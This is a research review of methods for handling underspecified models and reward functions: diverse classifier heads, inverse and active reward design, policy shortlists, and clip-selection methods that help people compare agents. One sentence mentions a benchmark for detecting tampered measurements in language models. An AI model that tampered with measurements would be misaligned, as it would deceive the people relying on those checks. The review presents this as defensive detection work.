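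Gains were smaller on less neatly arranged data. On slides of lymph tissue from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis identified tumours with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best rival that also used unlabelled data. Another test was to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with the condition already have a chest drain to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain instead. Among patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.737. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.)

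DivDis did badly on the original CelebA benchmark, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs and hair colour is linked to gender. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a second time with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. JTT's developers had tuned it using labels that marked each photograph's group. With tuning on average accuracy alone, JTT fell to 40.6% while DivDis stayed at 55.0%. JTT's lead therefore depended on the group labels, but 55% is still close to guessing on a two-way question. The original data contains some photographs that break the link between hair colour and gender, and JTT is designed to exploit such examples.

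Lee, Yao and Finn also built four CelebA tasks from other pairs of attributes and removed every such counterexample. DivDis scored between 67% and 86% on the worst group and had the highest score on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which paired wavy hair with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1%, below the 71.9% of ordinary training. Ordinary training had probably already found the right feature, so forcing a second head away from it would have helped little.

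### What the unlabelled data has to contain

The cow-and-camel table assumed that animal and background were unrelated in the target pictures. If instead only 10% of the target pictures show an animal on the wrong background, the animal classifier and the background classifier agree on 90% of the pictures, and their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. The DivDis loss penalises mutual information, so it penalises the pair of heads the developer wants. Training pushes the second head towards some other rule that disagrees with the first on half of the pictures, whether or not that rule makes sense.

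*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compared DivDis with D-BAT while varying the share of unlabelled pictures on which the shortcut was wrong. D-BAT, the method of *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022), trains models one after another and pushes each to disagree with the earlier ones on unlabelled data. DivDis worked best when the shortcut was wrong on half of the unlabelled pictures, and D-BAT when it was wrong on all of them. Moving away from the ideal share lowered either method's accuracy by up to 30 points. In a two-dimensional example where the share was half, D-BAT's second classifier was the exact opposite of the shortcut, as in the second row of the table.

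A later method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), reduces this dependence by requiring less disagreement. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) describe it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Concept extrapolation means applying a concept learned from the training data to a new setting, where features that used to occur together no longer do. With two heads, ACE finds the unlabelled pictures most likely to get "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second, and trains the heads to give those answers more confidently. It does the same for the opposite combination. It does not train the heads to disagree on the other unlabelled pictures, so they can still agree on an ordinary cow in a field.

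The developer still has to set a minimum for how often the two rules disagree. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on six datasets, varying the true rate of disagreement. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE outperformed the other methods when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With the minimum set at 50%, it outperformed them at rates of 50% and above but did poorly at lower rates. They propose estimating the rate from changes in a validation loss, which requires no target labels. In an early application to language models, ACE performed competitively on a benchmark for detecting tampered measurements, without access to the untrusted measurements.

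Suitable unlabelled data may be hard to get, and training for disagreement can be slow. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes an existing approach to such training as requiring a lot of computation. *DIVERSE* avoids retraining by adding small adjustable layers to a finished model and searching for settings that change individual answers but maintain accuracy. Its tests covered three image datasets, including handwritten digits and chest X-rays.

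Training candidates to disagree and then picking one is worthwhile only if the new setting differs substantially from the old one. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that near-optimal models remain near-optimal after a small shift in the inputs. A developer facing only such a shift loses little by keeping whichever good model training returns.

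### When no head learns the right rule

In another experiment, Lee, Yao and Finn joined four small pictures into one: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a picture from CIFAR, a collection of images of animals and vehicles. In the training data, each of the four pictures predicted the label perfectly. They trained four heads, so ideally each head would have learned to use a different picture. The best head for the digit scored 99.4%, the best for the house number 75.1% and the best for the clothing 66.1%. The best for the CIFAR picture scored 53.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and the benchmark's upper bound of 68.7%. A person who wanted a classifier for the CIFAR picture would have had no useful head to choose, even with perfect information about all four.

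Benoit and colleagues made the same point more generally by assuming that the best candidate is always chosen, so any failure they found came from the candidate set. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network and its earlier training. Using the second-best option instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, no option was best on both datasets, and good scores on a standard image test did not reliably identify a good option.

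Training more candidates did not solve the problem on Waterbirds. D-BAT's best model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% whether the method trained two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed at around 50%, and its performance fell with many more heads. These runs used the second-best networks, to see whether extra candidates would close the gap. Extra heads did help in the collage experiment, where going from two to four raised accuracy on the house number from 66.5% to 75.1%. The collages were designed to have four useful features, so the extra heads had useful features left to learn.

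The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled pictures. With one set, a simple network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 77.0%. So a developer can't choose one network and reuse it for every candidate set.

Disagreement among candidates does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. For example, there are sixteen ways to answer a yes-or-no question about four target pictures. A developer could pick seven of them so that any two disagree on at least half of the pictures, yet none gets more than two right. Benoit and colleagues prove the general version: for n pictures, 2n − 1 such candidates can all do no better than chance. DivDis works in practice because networks tend to learn certain kinds of feature, which sometimes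 include the one the developer wants.

### Agents and reward models

Differences between agents can be even harder to see than differences between classifiers. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several policies to imitate the same expert. They used formal verification, which works through every relevant state a policy can reach, to confirm that some of the policies behaved identically. Some of these policies still relied on different inputs, but someone comparing their behavior in that environment would find no disagreement. When the environment changed, the policies no longer did equally well, and combining them could be more reliable than picking one.

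*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) also combines candidates, which here are heads on a reward model. Its method, HyRe, adds 100 heads to a model with two billion parameters, making it only 0.03% larger. The heads differ because fixed random networks are added to them, and no training term rewards disagreement. A user labels a few pairs of answers, and each head gets a weight proportional to e^(−number of mistakes), so a head with one mistake counts about 7.4 times as much as a head with three.

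On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the original model scored 88.4% and an equal average of the heads scored 87.1%. Weighting the heads using one labelled pair for each type of data gave 86.5%, five pairs gave 88.5%, and ten gave 89.7%. The best possible weighting of the same heads, calculated from the test answers, would have scored 93.1%, which is 3.4 points higher than the result with ten pairs.

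Reweighting the heads can't produce a preference that no mixture of them expresses. On comparisons about harmlessness, reweighting raised the ensemble's accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%. Fine-tuning on harmlessness data raised it to 73.3%, but cut accuracy on helpfulness to 32.1%. On four datasets with real shifts in the data, including wildlife photographs and online comments, HyRe did no better than averaging the heads equally. Lee, Williams and colleagues suspect that the heads didn't cover the right behaviour.

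The clearest example of a person choosing between deliberately different goals comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the right end earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent trained this way often runs past the coin when the coin is somewhere else.

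*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied ACE to this game. The agent explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places. ACE used the recorded images to produce two reward functions, which are rules that score behaviour. One gave high scores for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the right-hand end. A person can look at one high-scoring image for each and pick the intended goal, which provides a single bit of information. The agent then trains on the chosen reward function.

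| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that only moves and jumps right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, averaging both reward functions | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person picks one | 71.7% |

Having two candidates added about six points over the standard agent, and the person's choice added another six. Anyone who knows the aim of the game could make that choice. The final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Some of the researchers worked for Aligned AI, and the algorithm was proprietary.

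More varied training data can fix the same fault without anyone choosing between candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a developer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before thinking to vary it. With ACE, the developer could learn that it matters from the two images.

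## Choosing between candidate reward functions

In the CoinRun experiment, the person picked a reward function and the agent then trained on it. A choice made this early affects everything the policy later does, including in places the person never looked at. Underspecification is also a problem, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

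### A reward function as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function, train an agent on it, watch the result, and adjust the function until the agent behaves well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the finished function only as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment where the designer tested it.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map has dirt, grass and targets, so the designer writes a reward function for those three and forgets about lava. A robot that takes this function literally will drive straight through lava on a later map.

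Inverse reward design works backwards from the written function, w, to the true one, r. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(w | r) = e^(β × V(r, w)) / Z(r)

V(r, w) is the average score, by the true reward r, of the behaviour that w produces in training. β sets how skilled the designer is, and at zero the designer picks at random. Z(r) is the sum of e^(β × V) over every function the designer could have written. Bayes' rule then gives

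P(r | w) ∝ P(r) × e^(β × V(r, w)) / Z(r)

Two possible true rewards that differ only in the value they assign to lava have the same V and the same Z, because the training map has no lava. Seeing w therefore doesn't change their relative probability, and the robot stays uncertain about lava.

To act on that uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw several reward functions from P(r | w) and have the robot plan for the worst of them. Some of these penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes round it. This helped even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each square of the map. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The behaviour in training then depended on the classifier's labels, so it was harder to find weights on the raw measurements that matched that behaviour and to estimate how uncertain those weights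 were. Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

### Offering a few functions at a time

A robot that could ask about unfamiliar things wouldn't have to avoid all of them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single written reward function with a series of small choices.

In one example, a traveller named Alice is designing a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. With a reward function that penalises only price, the agent picks a $6 flight. Alice adds a penalty for stops, the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight, and the design looks finished. But the function doesn't penalise overnight flights, and the agent later buys one. More testing on the same flights would not have revealed the problem, because the agent already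 picks the right one.

The active method would offer Alice two deliberately incomplete reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads the agent to the $6 flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight Alice wants, but choosing the second shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than the saving. The procedure is:

1. The system samples a pool of 100 reward functions and computes how an agent would behave in the training environment under each.
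2. It builds a small set from the pool, each time adding the function that most increases the expected information gain.
3. The person picks the function that gives the best behaviour in the training environment.
4. The system updates its probabilities with the formula above, except that Z(r) now covers only the functions in the set.
5. It goes back to step 2 and builds the next set.

Expected information gain, which is also used to choose which inputs to label, is here the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Without the subtraction, the system might keep presenting pairs of equally bad behaviours, where the answer is unpredictable only because the person is guessing.

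Mindermann and colleagues tested the method in two simple environments. In one, an agent chose among 100 flights described by 20 features. In the other, an agent moved around a 10×10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects, approaching the hot ones and avoiding the cold ones. Each run had 20 questions. After each question, they measured regret in environments the system had not seen. Regret here means the true reward lost by planning with the system's current estimate of the reward.

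When sets were chosen at random, large sets gave lower regret on the first question, but small sets overtook full inverse reward design after as few as five questions. Choosing from a large set quickly identifies the best behaviour in training, and after that the useful information is how the worse behaviours compare. A perfectly rational designer choosing once among five functions can give only five different answers, while pairwise choices among the same five can reveal any of 120 rankings. Actively chosen sets of five did substantially better than both random sets of five and full inverse reward design, and often recovered the true reward function completely.

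These tests used a simulated person whose choices followed the same formula the system used to interpret them. Mindermann and colleagues also assumed that larger sets don't make people choose worse, an assumption they call unrealistic. A real person answering twenty questions with five functions each would have to inspect up to 100 behaviours.

In one test, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the system considered only rewards that add up the features separately. It became nearly certain of a wrong answer and had high regret in new environments. When it also considered the more complicated rewards, it could learn them from questions about simple ones.

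The questions also can't reveal a preference about something missing from the training environment, so Alice would never learn to penalise overnight flights if none were on offer. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) addresses this by changing the environment instead of the set of functions. Its system proposes new environments to the designer, chosen for how much the designer's response should reveal about the true reward.

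### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same formula covers many other kinds of feedback. Each needs a set of options and a rule that links every option to some behaviour. Someone comparing two video clips chooses from two options. Someone who switches a robot off also chooses from two, since the alternative was to let it carry on. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from every way of doing it, and a designer who writes a reward function chooses from every function they could have written. The probability of picking option c from the set C is

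P(c | r, C) = e^(β × r(c)) / Σ e^(β × r(c′)), summed over every option c′ in C

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour linked to c. This formula is called a softmax. With two options and β at 1, it is the Bradley-Terry model used to fit reward models.

Suppose the bus company has three candidate reward functions, for speed, comfort and caution, and trains a policy on each. The table shows how each policy's driving on the test route scores under each reward function.

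| What the safety officer wants | Speed policy | Comfort policy | Caution policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Caution | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The officer watches a clip of each and picks the caution policy. With β at 1, the probability of that pick is e⁰ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 4% if the officer wants speed, 26% if the officer wants comfort, and 71% if the officer wants caution. If all three goals were equally likely beforehand, rescaling these numbers to sum to one gives their new probabilities, 4%, 26% and 70%. Comfort stays fairly likely because the caution policy also gives a comfortable ride. Assuming a more reliable officer, with β at 2, would raise the probability of caution to 88%.

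Jeon and colleagues also let a system choose which kind of feedback to request. In their environments, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were more informative later. Mindermann and colleagues found a similar pattern with large and small sets.

### When the system is wrong about the options

The calculation requires an accurate record of the options the officer had. Suppose the officer wants caution, but the third clip fails to load and the officer picks comfort over speed. If the system excludes the missing clip from the calculation, it puts comfort at 49% and caution at 45%. If it includes the clip, it counts it as one the officer rejected, and puts comfort at 65% and caution at 24%.

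Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Simulated people demonstrated routes across four 20×20 grids with lava. For each kind of mistake, regret measures how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. Negative regret means that the mistaken robot did better.

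| The robot's mistake about the options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Left some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some | Yes | −0.04 |
| Left some out and added others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some | No | 0.228 |
| Left some out and added others | No | 2.059 |

The first three mistakes were close to harmless on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped. Individual cases can still go badly, but an equal benefit in the case with the sets swapped offsets any harm.

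In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in the worst case. The person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the least bad. The robot wrongly assumed that the other options were better than the one picked, so it inferred that the person liked long routes and lava.

The robot's confidence was a poor predictor of regret. It tended to be overconfident in the first and third rows, where average regret was near zero, and underconfident in the fourth.

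Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a larger set of options when in doubt, since this makes the last kind of mistake less likely. But a larger set can still hurt, as in another of their experiments, where regret was 0.666. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The advice is safest when the person has considered the best option.

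Showing a person a short list on a screen removes much of the guesswork about which options they were choosing from, because the system has a record of what it displayed. That record doesn't show which options the person paid attention to, though, and they may have overlooked some of them.

### How well people choose

Mindermann and colleagues left open whether real designers would choose well. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small game. The agent had to find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants could read both functions and watch 12 clips that an expert had supposedly ranked, but they didn't see how an agent trained on either function would behave.

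The experts, choosing between two reward functions, picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result. These poor results suggest that a short list of candidates helps little if people see only the formulas.

Participants did much better when they also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs of clips on which the function and the expert agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Four clips make six pairs, so a function that disagrees with the expert on one pair scores (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. When they saw the score, participants chose correctly 93% of the time, and adding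 a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. They also reported a lower workload.

Those figures probably overstate how well the method works. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own measure of success, so it contained no human mistakes, and a participant could do well by picking the higher score. The method also needs someone to rank the clips, though this may be quick, since twelve well-chosen clips gave nearly the same scores as 1,200 in this game.

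Writing a reward function takes far more work than picking one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights by hand for a simulated moon lander. Practitioners adjusted the weights 50 times on average without an alignment score and 44 times with one, and the score was based on an expert's comparisons of 148 pairs of clips. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not.

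AI systems can take over most of this work, including the choice. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a racing game in which a language model writes a batch of reward functions. The system keeps those with the highest alignment scores and trains an agent on each. A second model compares the agents in pairs, using video and driving data, and picks a winner. A person then comments on the winner, and the language model uses the comments to write the next batch. The person never sees the losing candidates, so no one notices if the second model undervalues a good one and rejects it.

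### Short lists for several objectives

Sometimes people agree on the reward functions but not on how to weigh them. A chatbot developer may want answers that are helpful, harmless and brief, and has to decide how much of each quality to give up for the others. Most people can't say in advance whether harmlessness should count for 30% or 40%, but they may recognise the balance they want when they see it.

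*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents PALM, an algorithm that makes a short list of policies for people to choose from. A policy's score is the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus an optional penalty for drifting from the original model. PALM looks for a list that, for any set of weights, includes at least one policy whose score is close to the best achievable.

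PALM starts with a grid of possible weights and trains a policy for one of them. It then trains a new policy only for weights where it can't show that an existing one is good enough, which it can often do without more training. Suppose the best possible score is 10 when only helpfulness counts and 8 when only harmlessness counts. With equal weights, no policy can score above 9, because its score is the average of its helpfulness and harmlessness scores. If an existing policy already scores 8.8 with equal weights, training another could gain at most 0.2. Finally, PALM removes any policy that the others make unnecessary.

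The largest lists had three to six policies. In one test with four rewards, PALM trained only 11 or 12 policies for a grid of 14,911 sets of weights, and kept five. The same lists did only moderately worse when Kim and colleagues scored them on all 19 rewards in the dataset.

Spacing the weights evenly can waste places on the list. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model with equal weights on two rewards gave almost the same answer as one that used only the second, so a developer comparing three evenly spaced models would have had effectively two answers to choose from. PALM instead selected weights of about 70% and 30%, and that model's answer differed from those of both models that used only one reward.

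*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to fairness between groups. It considers rules that range from maximising the average benefit to maximising the benefit of whoever gets least. If one policy gives two groups 5 points each and another gives them 2 and 10, the second has the higher average, but the first gives more to the group that gets least. The paper's algorithm finds a list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every rule in the range.

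One of their tests used data from a health programme in India that sends mothers automated messages and whose health workers can telephone only some of them each week. A single policy achieved at least 92.4% of the best possible score under every rule, and using the better of two policies for each rule raised this to 98.2%, so by that measure staff had little need for a list. But the policies in a list of three differed clearly in who benefited, by age and education, and staff might care about those differences even when the overall scores are close.

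These experiments measured how well the lists covered the possible trade-offs, not how well people chose from them. An alternative is to learn each user's weights by asking that user to compare policies, as in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023). That requires answers from every user, whereas a developer can make one list and offer it to everybody as presets. The developer can also test five models more thoroughly than five hundred. But the list covers only trade-offs between the rewards used to make it, so if none of those rewards penalises confident wrong answers about medicine, every model on the list may give them.

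## Showing people the situations in which two agents act differently

In Muslimani and colleagues' first study, the practitioners who chose badly between reward functions never saw how the resulting agents behaved. For agents that act in a game or a driving simulator, video clips are an obvious way to show this. But nobody can watch everything an agent does, so an algorithm usually picks the clips, and the clips it picks can change which agent people choose.

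### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research from philosophy and cognitive science showing that people usually give contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. For example, Elizabeth might have opened the door rather than leave it closed because the room was hot, and opened the door rather than the window because the window was stuck. Contrastive explanations are usually easier to produce than complete ones because they can leave out every cause that the fact and the foil share.

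When someone has to choose between two policies, each can be explained by how it differs from the other. For example, a full description of how policy A drives would be enormous, but a description of where A and B act differently may be short.

### A separate summary for each agent

Early methods summarised one agent at a time. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select clips using the agent's Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The importance of a state is

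I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), taken over the available actions a

At a motorway exit, leaving might have a Q-value of 10 and driving on a Q-value of 2, so the importance is the difference, 8. At a city corner where the next turning is nearly as good, the values might be 10 and 9.5, so the importance is only 0.5. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps five clips, each built around a moment of high importance.

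Amir and Amir tested these clips on three agents trained to play a version of Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents scored about 2,300, 2,700 and 3,800 points on average. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and picked one to play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better player. The odds of a correct pick were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. The strongest agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and people rated it lower for doing so.

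The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so Amir and Amir also tried a version that favours variety. In a second experiment with 48 people, this version improved choices between the two weakest agents.

People's confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had chosen well. In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips on only one pair of agents, and people were no more confident in their choices on that pair. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short video is enough because they don't know what it left out.

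HIGHLIGHTS can fail to show how two competent agents differ. Two good drivers will both have high-importance states at the motorway exit, and both will take it, so their summaries will show the same manoeuvre even if they drive quite differently elsewhere. If the summaries show different places, the viewer doesn't see what one driver would have done in the other's position.

### How DISAGREEMENTS picks its clips

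Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, address this with an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which runs both agents through the same situations:

1. One agent, the leader, plays through a simulated episode. At every state, the algorithm checks which action the other agent would take.
2. When the actions differ, the algorithm saves the state and lets the other agent continue alone for a few steps.
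3. It returns that agent to the saved state, and both follow the leader until the next disagreement.
4. After ten episodes, it ranks the disagreements and keeps the top five, leaving out clips that overlap too much.
5. The agents swap roles and the process repeats, because the leader determines which situations come up.

The viewer gets two videos, one for each leader. Both agents appear on screen together, so the viewer can watch them part ways.

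Ranking the disagreements takes some care. Two cars that pass a lorry on opposite sides may be back in the same place seconds later, however bad each car's Q-values make the other's action look. Amitai and Amir therefore rank a disagreement by how different the situations are in which the agents end up. Their Q-values may be on different scales, so the algorithm first rescales each agent's values to run from 0 to 1:

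Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

It then values a state by adding both agents' best rescaled Q-values, and compares the two end states:

V(s) = max Q′_leader(s, a) + max Q′_other(s, a)

importance = |V(leader's end state) − V(other agent's end state)|

Suppose the algorithm compares the two bus policies from the start of this report. In each sum below, policy A's valuation comes first and policy B's second.

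| Disagreement | Value of A's end state | Value of B's end state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pulls out into a small gap and has to brake | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
| They pass a parked lorry at different speeds | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 | 0.1 |
| A waits for a pedestrian and B carries on | 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0 |

The small-gap clip ranks first because A's end state scores well above B's under both valuations. The lorry clip ranks near the bottom, as it should. But the pedestrian clip gets an importance of zero, because waiting scores 0.6 higher than carrying on under A's valuation and 0.6 lower under B's. The safety officer chose A because of that clip, and this ranking would have left it out.

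Adding the two agents' valuations works well for finding the more skilful one, since the less skilful agent often ends up in a state that both rate as bad. It can fail when two capable policies have opposite priorities, which is when a person's judgement matters most.

### Two user studies

Amitai and Amir first tested the clips on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was worse at seeing oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and one with half the training averaged 50,000. The 74 participants, recruited online, saw either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS videos for each of the three pairs of agents and picked the better player.

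DISAGREEMENTS led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs. An earlier version of the paper (Amitai and Amir, 2021) also reports effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, which equal the difference between the two groups' success rates when answers are either right or wrong. DISAGREEMENTS therefore raised the success rate by about 49 percentage points for each pair that included the expert, and by about 24 points for the two weaker agents. However, people who saw the DISAGREEMENTS clips were not significantly more confident.

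A single clip of the expert's frog hopping back and forth between logs may explain much of HIGHLIGHTS' poor results. Several participants described the expert as indecisive. With only five clips per agent, one odd clip can make an agent look worse than another that scores half as high.

Some of the gain may have come from how the situations were presented, not just which ones were chosen. DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on screen together, and according to the 2021 version, its videos ran more slowly to make them easier to follow.

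The second study was about the agents' character instead of their skill. Amitai and Amir trained three agents to drive on a busy motorway. One earned rewards for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from nearby cars, and the third for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. The 45 participants saw pairs of these agents and judged which one in each pair showed more of a given trait. Every participant used both kinds of summary.

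Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on one pair, the distance-keeper against the right-lane driver. This was mostly luck, because all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeper showed it in the right-hand lane. On one question about the other pair, participants did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. In some clips, the clear-lane agent had no cars in front of it and drove faster than the other agent, so it looked careless about distance. Those clips didn't show what it would do with a car ahead. Participants had no clear overall preference between the two methods.

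### Separating priorities from skill

Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, look for the disagreements that DISAGREEMENTS can rank too low. They collect disagreements in the same way but keep only those that meet three conditions:

- Both agents strongly favour their own action. The algorithm converts each agent's Q-values into shares that add up to one, and the average of the two top shares must exceed 0.8.
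- The agents' valuations of the state where they part differ by less than 0.1.
- A's valuation of A's end state and B's valuation of B's end state also differ by less than 0.1.

The pedestrian clip passes the last test because each policy values its own end state at 0.9. If one policy values its own end state much lower, the cause is more likely a lack of skill, and the method discards the disagreement.

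Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that has to merge into a lane with another car in it. They compared a cautious policy, which slowed down and merged behind the other car, with policies whose reward gave increasing weight to progress along the road.

| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the cautious policy | Disagreements that met all three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 |
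| 2 | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 |

At a weight of 1 the policy still merged behind the other car, so zero was the right answer. At higher weights it sped up and merged in front. Two policies trained on the same reward for the same length of time also disagreed in roughly 1,800 to 2,900 cases, none of which met the conditions. The number of disagreements is therefore a poor indicator of whether two policies have different priorities.

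As intended, the method also rejected every disagreement between a competent policy and one with too little training, so a developer who used only this filter could miss that one of the policies can't drive. The final explanation is also hard to use. It is that the cautious policy prefers states with smaller x and y (position), h (heading) and v (speed), and larger u (steering angle). Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether this explanation helps anyone choose between policies.

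### When only the clips change

A more recent experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of clip selection. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected individual moves they disliked. The system then found the pre-trained policy that best matched their corrections and offered it as an update. Five times, participants saw the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change.

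One group of participants saw the two policies on the board they had just corrected, a second group saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the policies' scores differed most. The right choice was the policy with the higher average score across 18 boards.

The group that saw the biggest differences made the most correct choices overall, significantly more than the group that saw the corrected board. Clips of the corrected board were best only for judging that board. Someone checking a fix will naturally look where the fault appeared, which can mislead them because they may learn little about how the agent behaves elsewhere. Solomon and colleagues also found that people tended to assume their feedback had helped, even though the instructions warned that updates could make the agent worse. Clips of the biggest differences made them better at spotting harmful updates.

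The system picked those boards using the game's true scores. A developer with reliable true scores could choose the higher-scoring policy without having a person watch clips. In practice, the algorithm has to estimate which differences matter.

### Dangers and places the clips miss

DISAGREEMENTS estimates the importance of a disagreement from the agents' own valuations, so it can miss a danger that neither agent's training penalised. Suppose the reward function penalised collisions but not near misses, and agent A gives a cyclist plenty of room while agent B passes within 30 centimetres. Both agents value the two end states at 0.7, so the importance is zero, although a person would want to see the clip.

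Amir and Amir had already warned that weak agents might not identify the states that people consider important, and suggested combining the valuations of several agents. That would help if only some agents underestimate the danger, but if they all trained on the same incomplete reward, the ranking would have to use another measure, such as a separate score for near misses.

The algorithm also can't rank a situation that its simulations never reach. With ten episodes for each leader, a situation that arises in one episode in a thousand has only about a 2% chance of appearing. Running more simulations would help and would take no human time, but it would still miss events that the simulator cannot produce.

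Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, deliberately put the agent in unfamiliar situations. They pause it at a random point, let a second policy steer it into a situation it would not normally enter, and then return control to the original policy. Because the agent gets there by ordinary moves, viewers see only situations it could actually reach.

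The test used a small building with four rooms. The agent had started in one room during training and usually failed when it started in another. After watching ten clips, people saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and picked which of three videos showed what it did next. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Clips people had watched | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random clips from the usual start | 4% |
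| Clips of important moments from the usual start | 15% |
| Clips from unfamiliar places | 36% |

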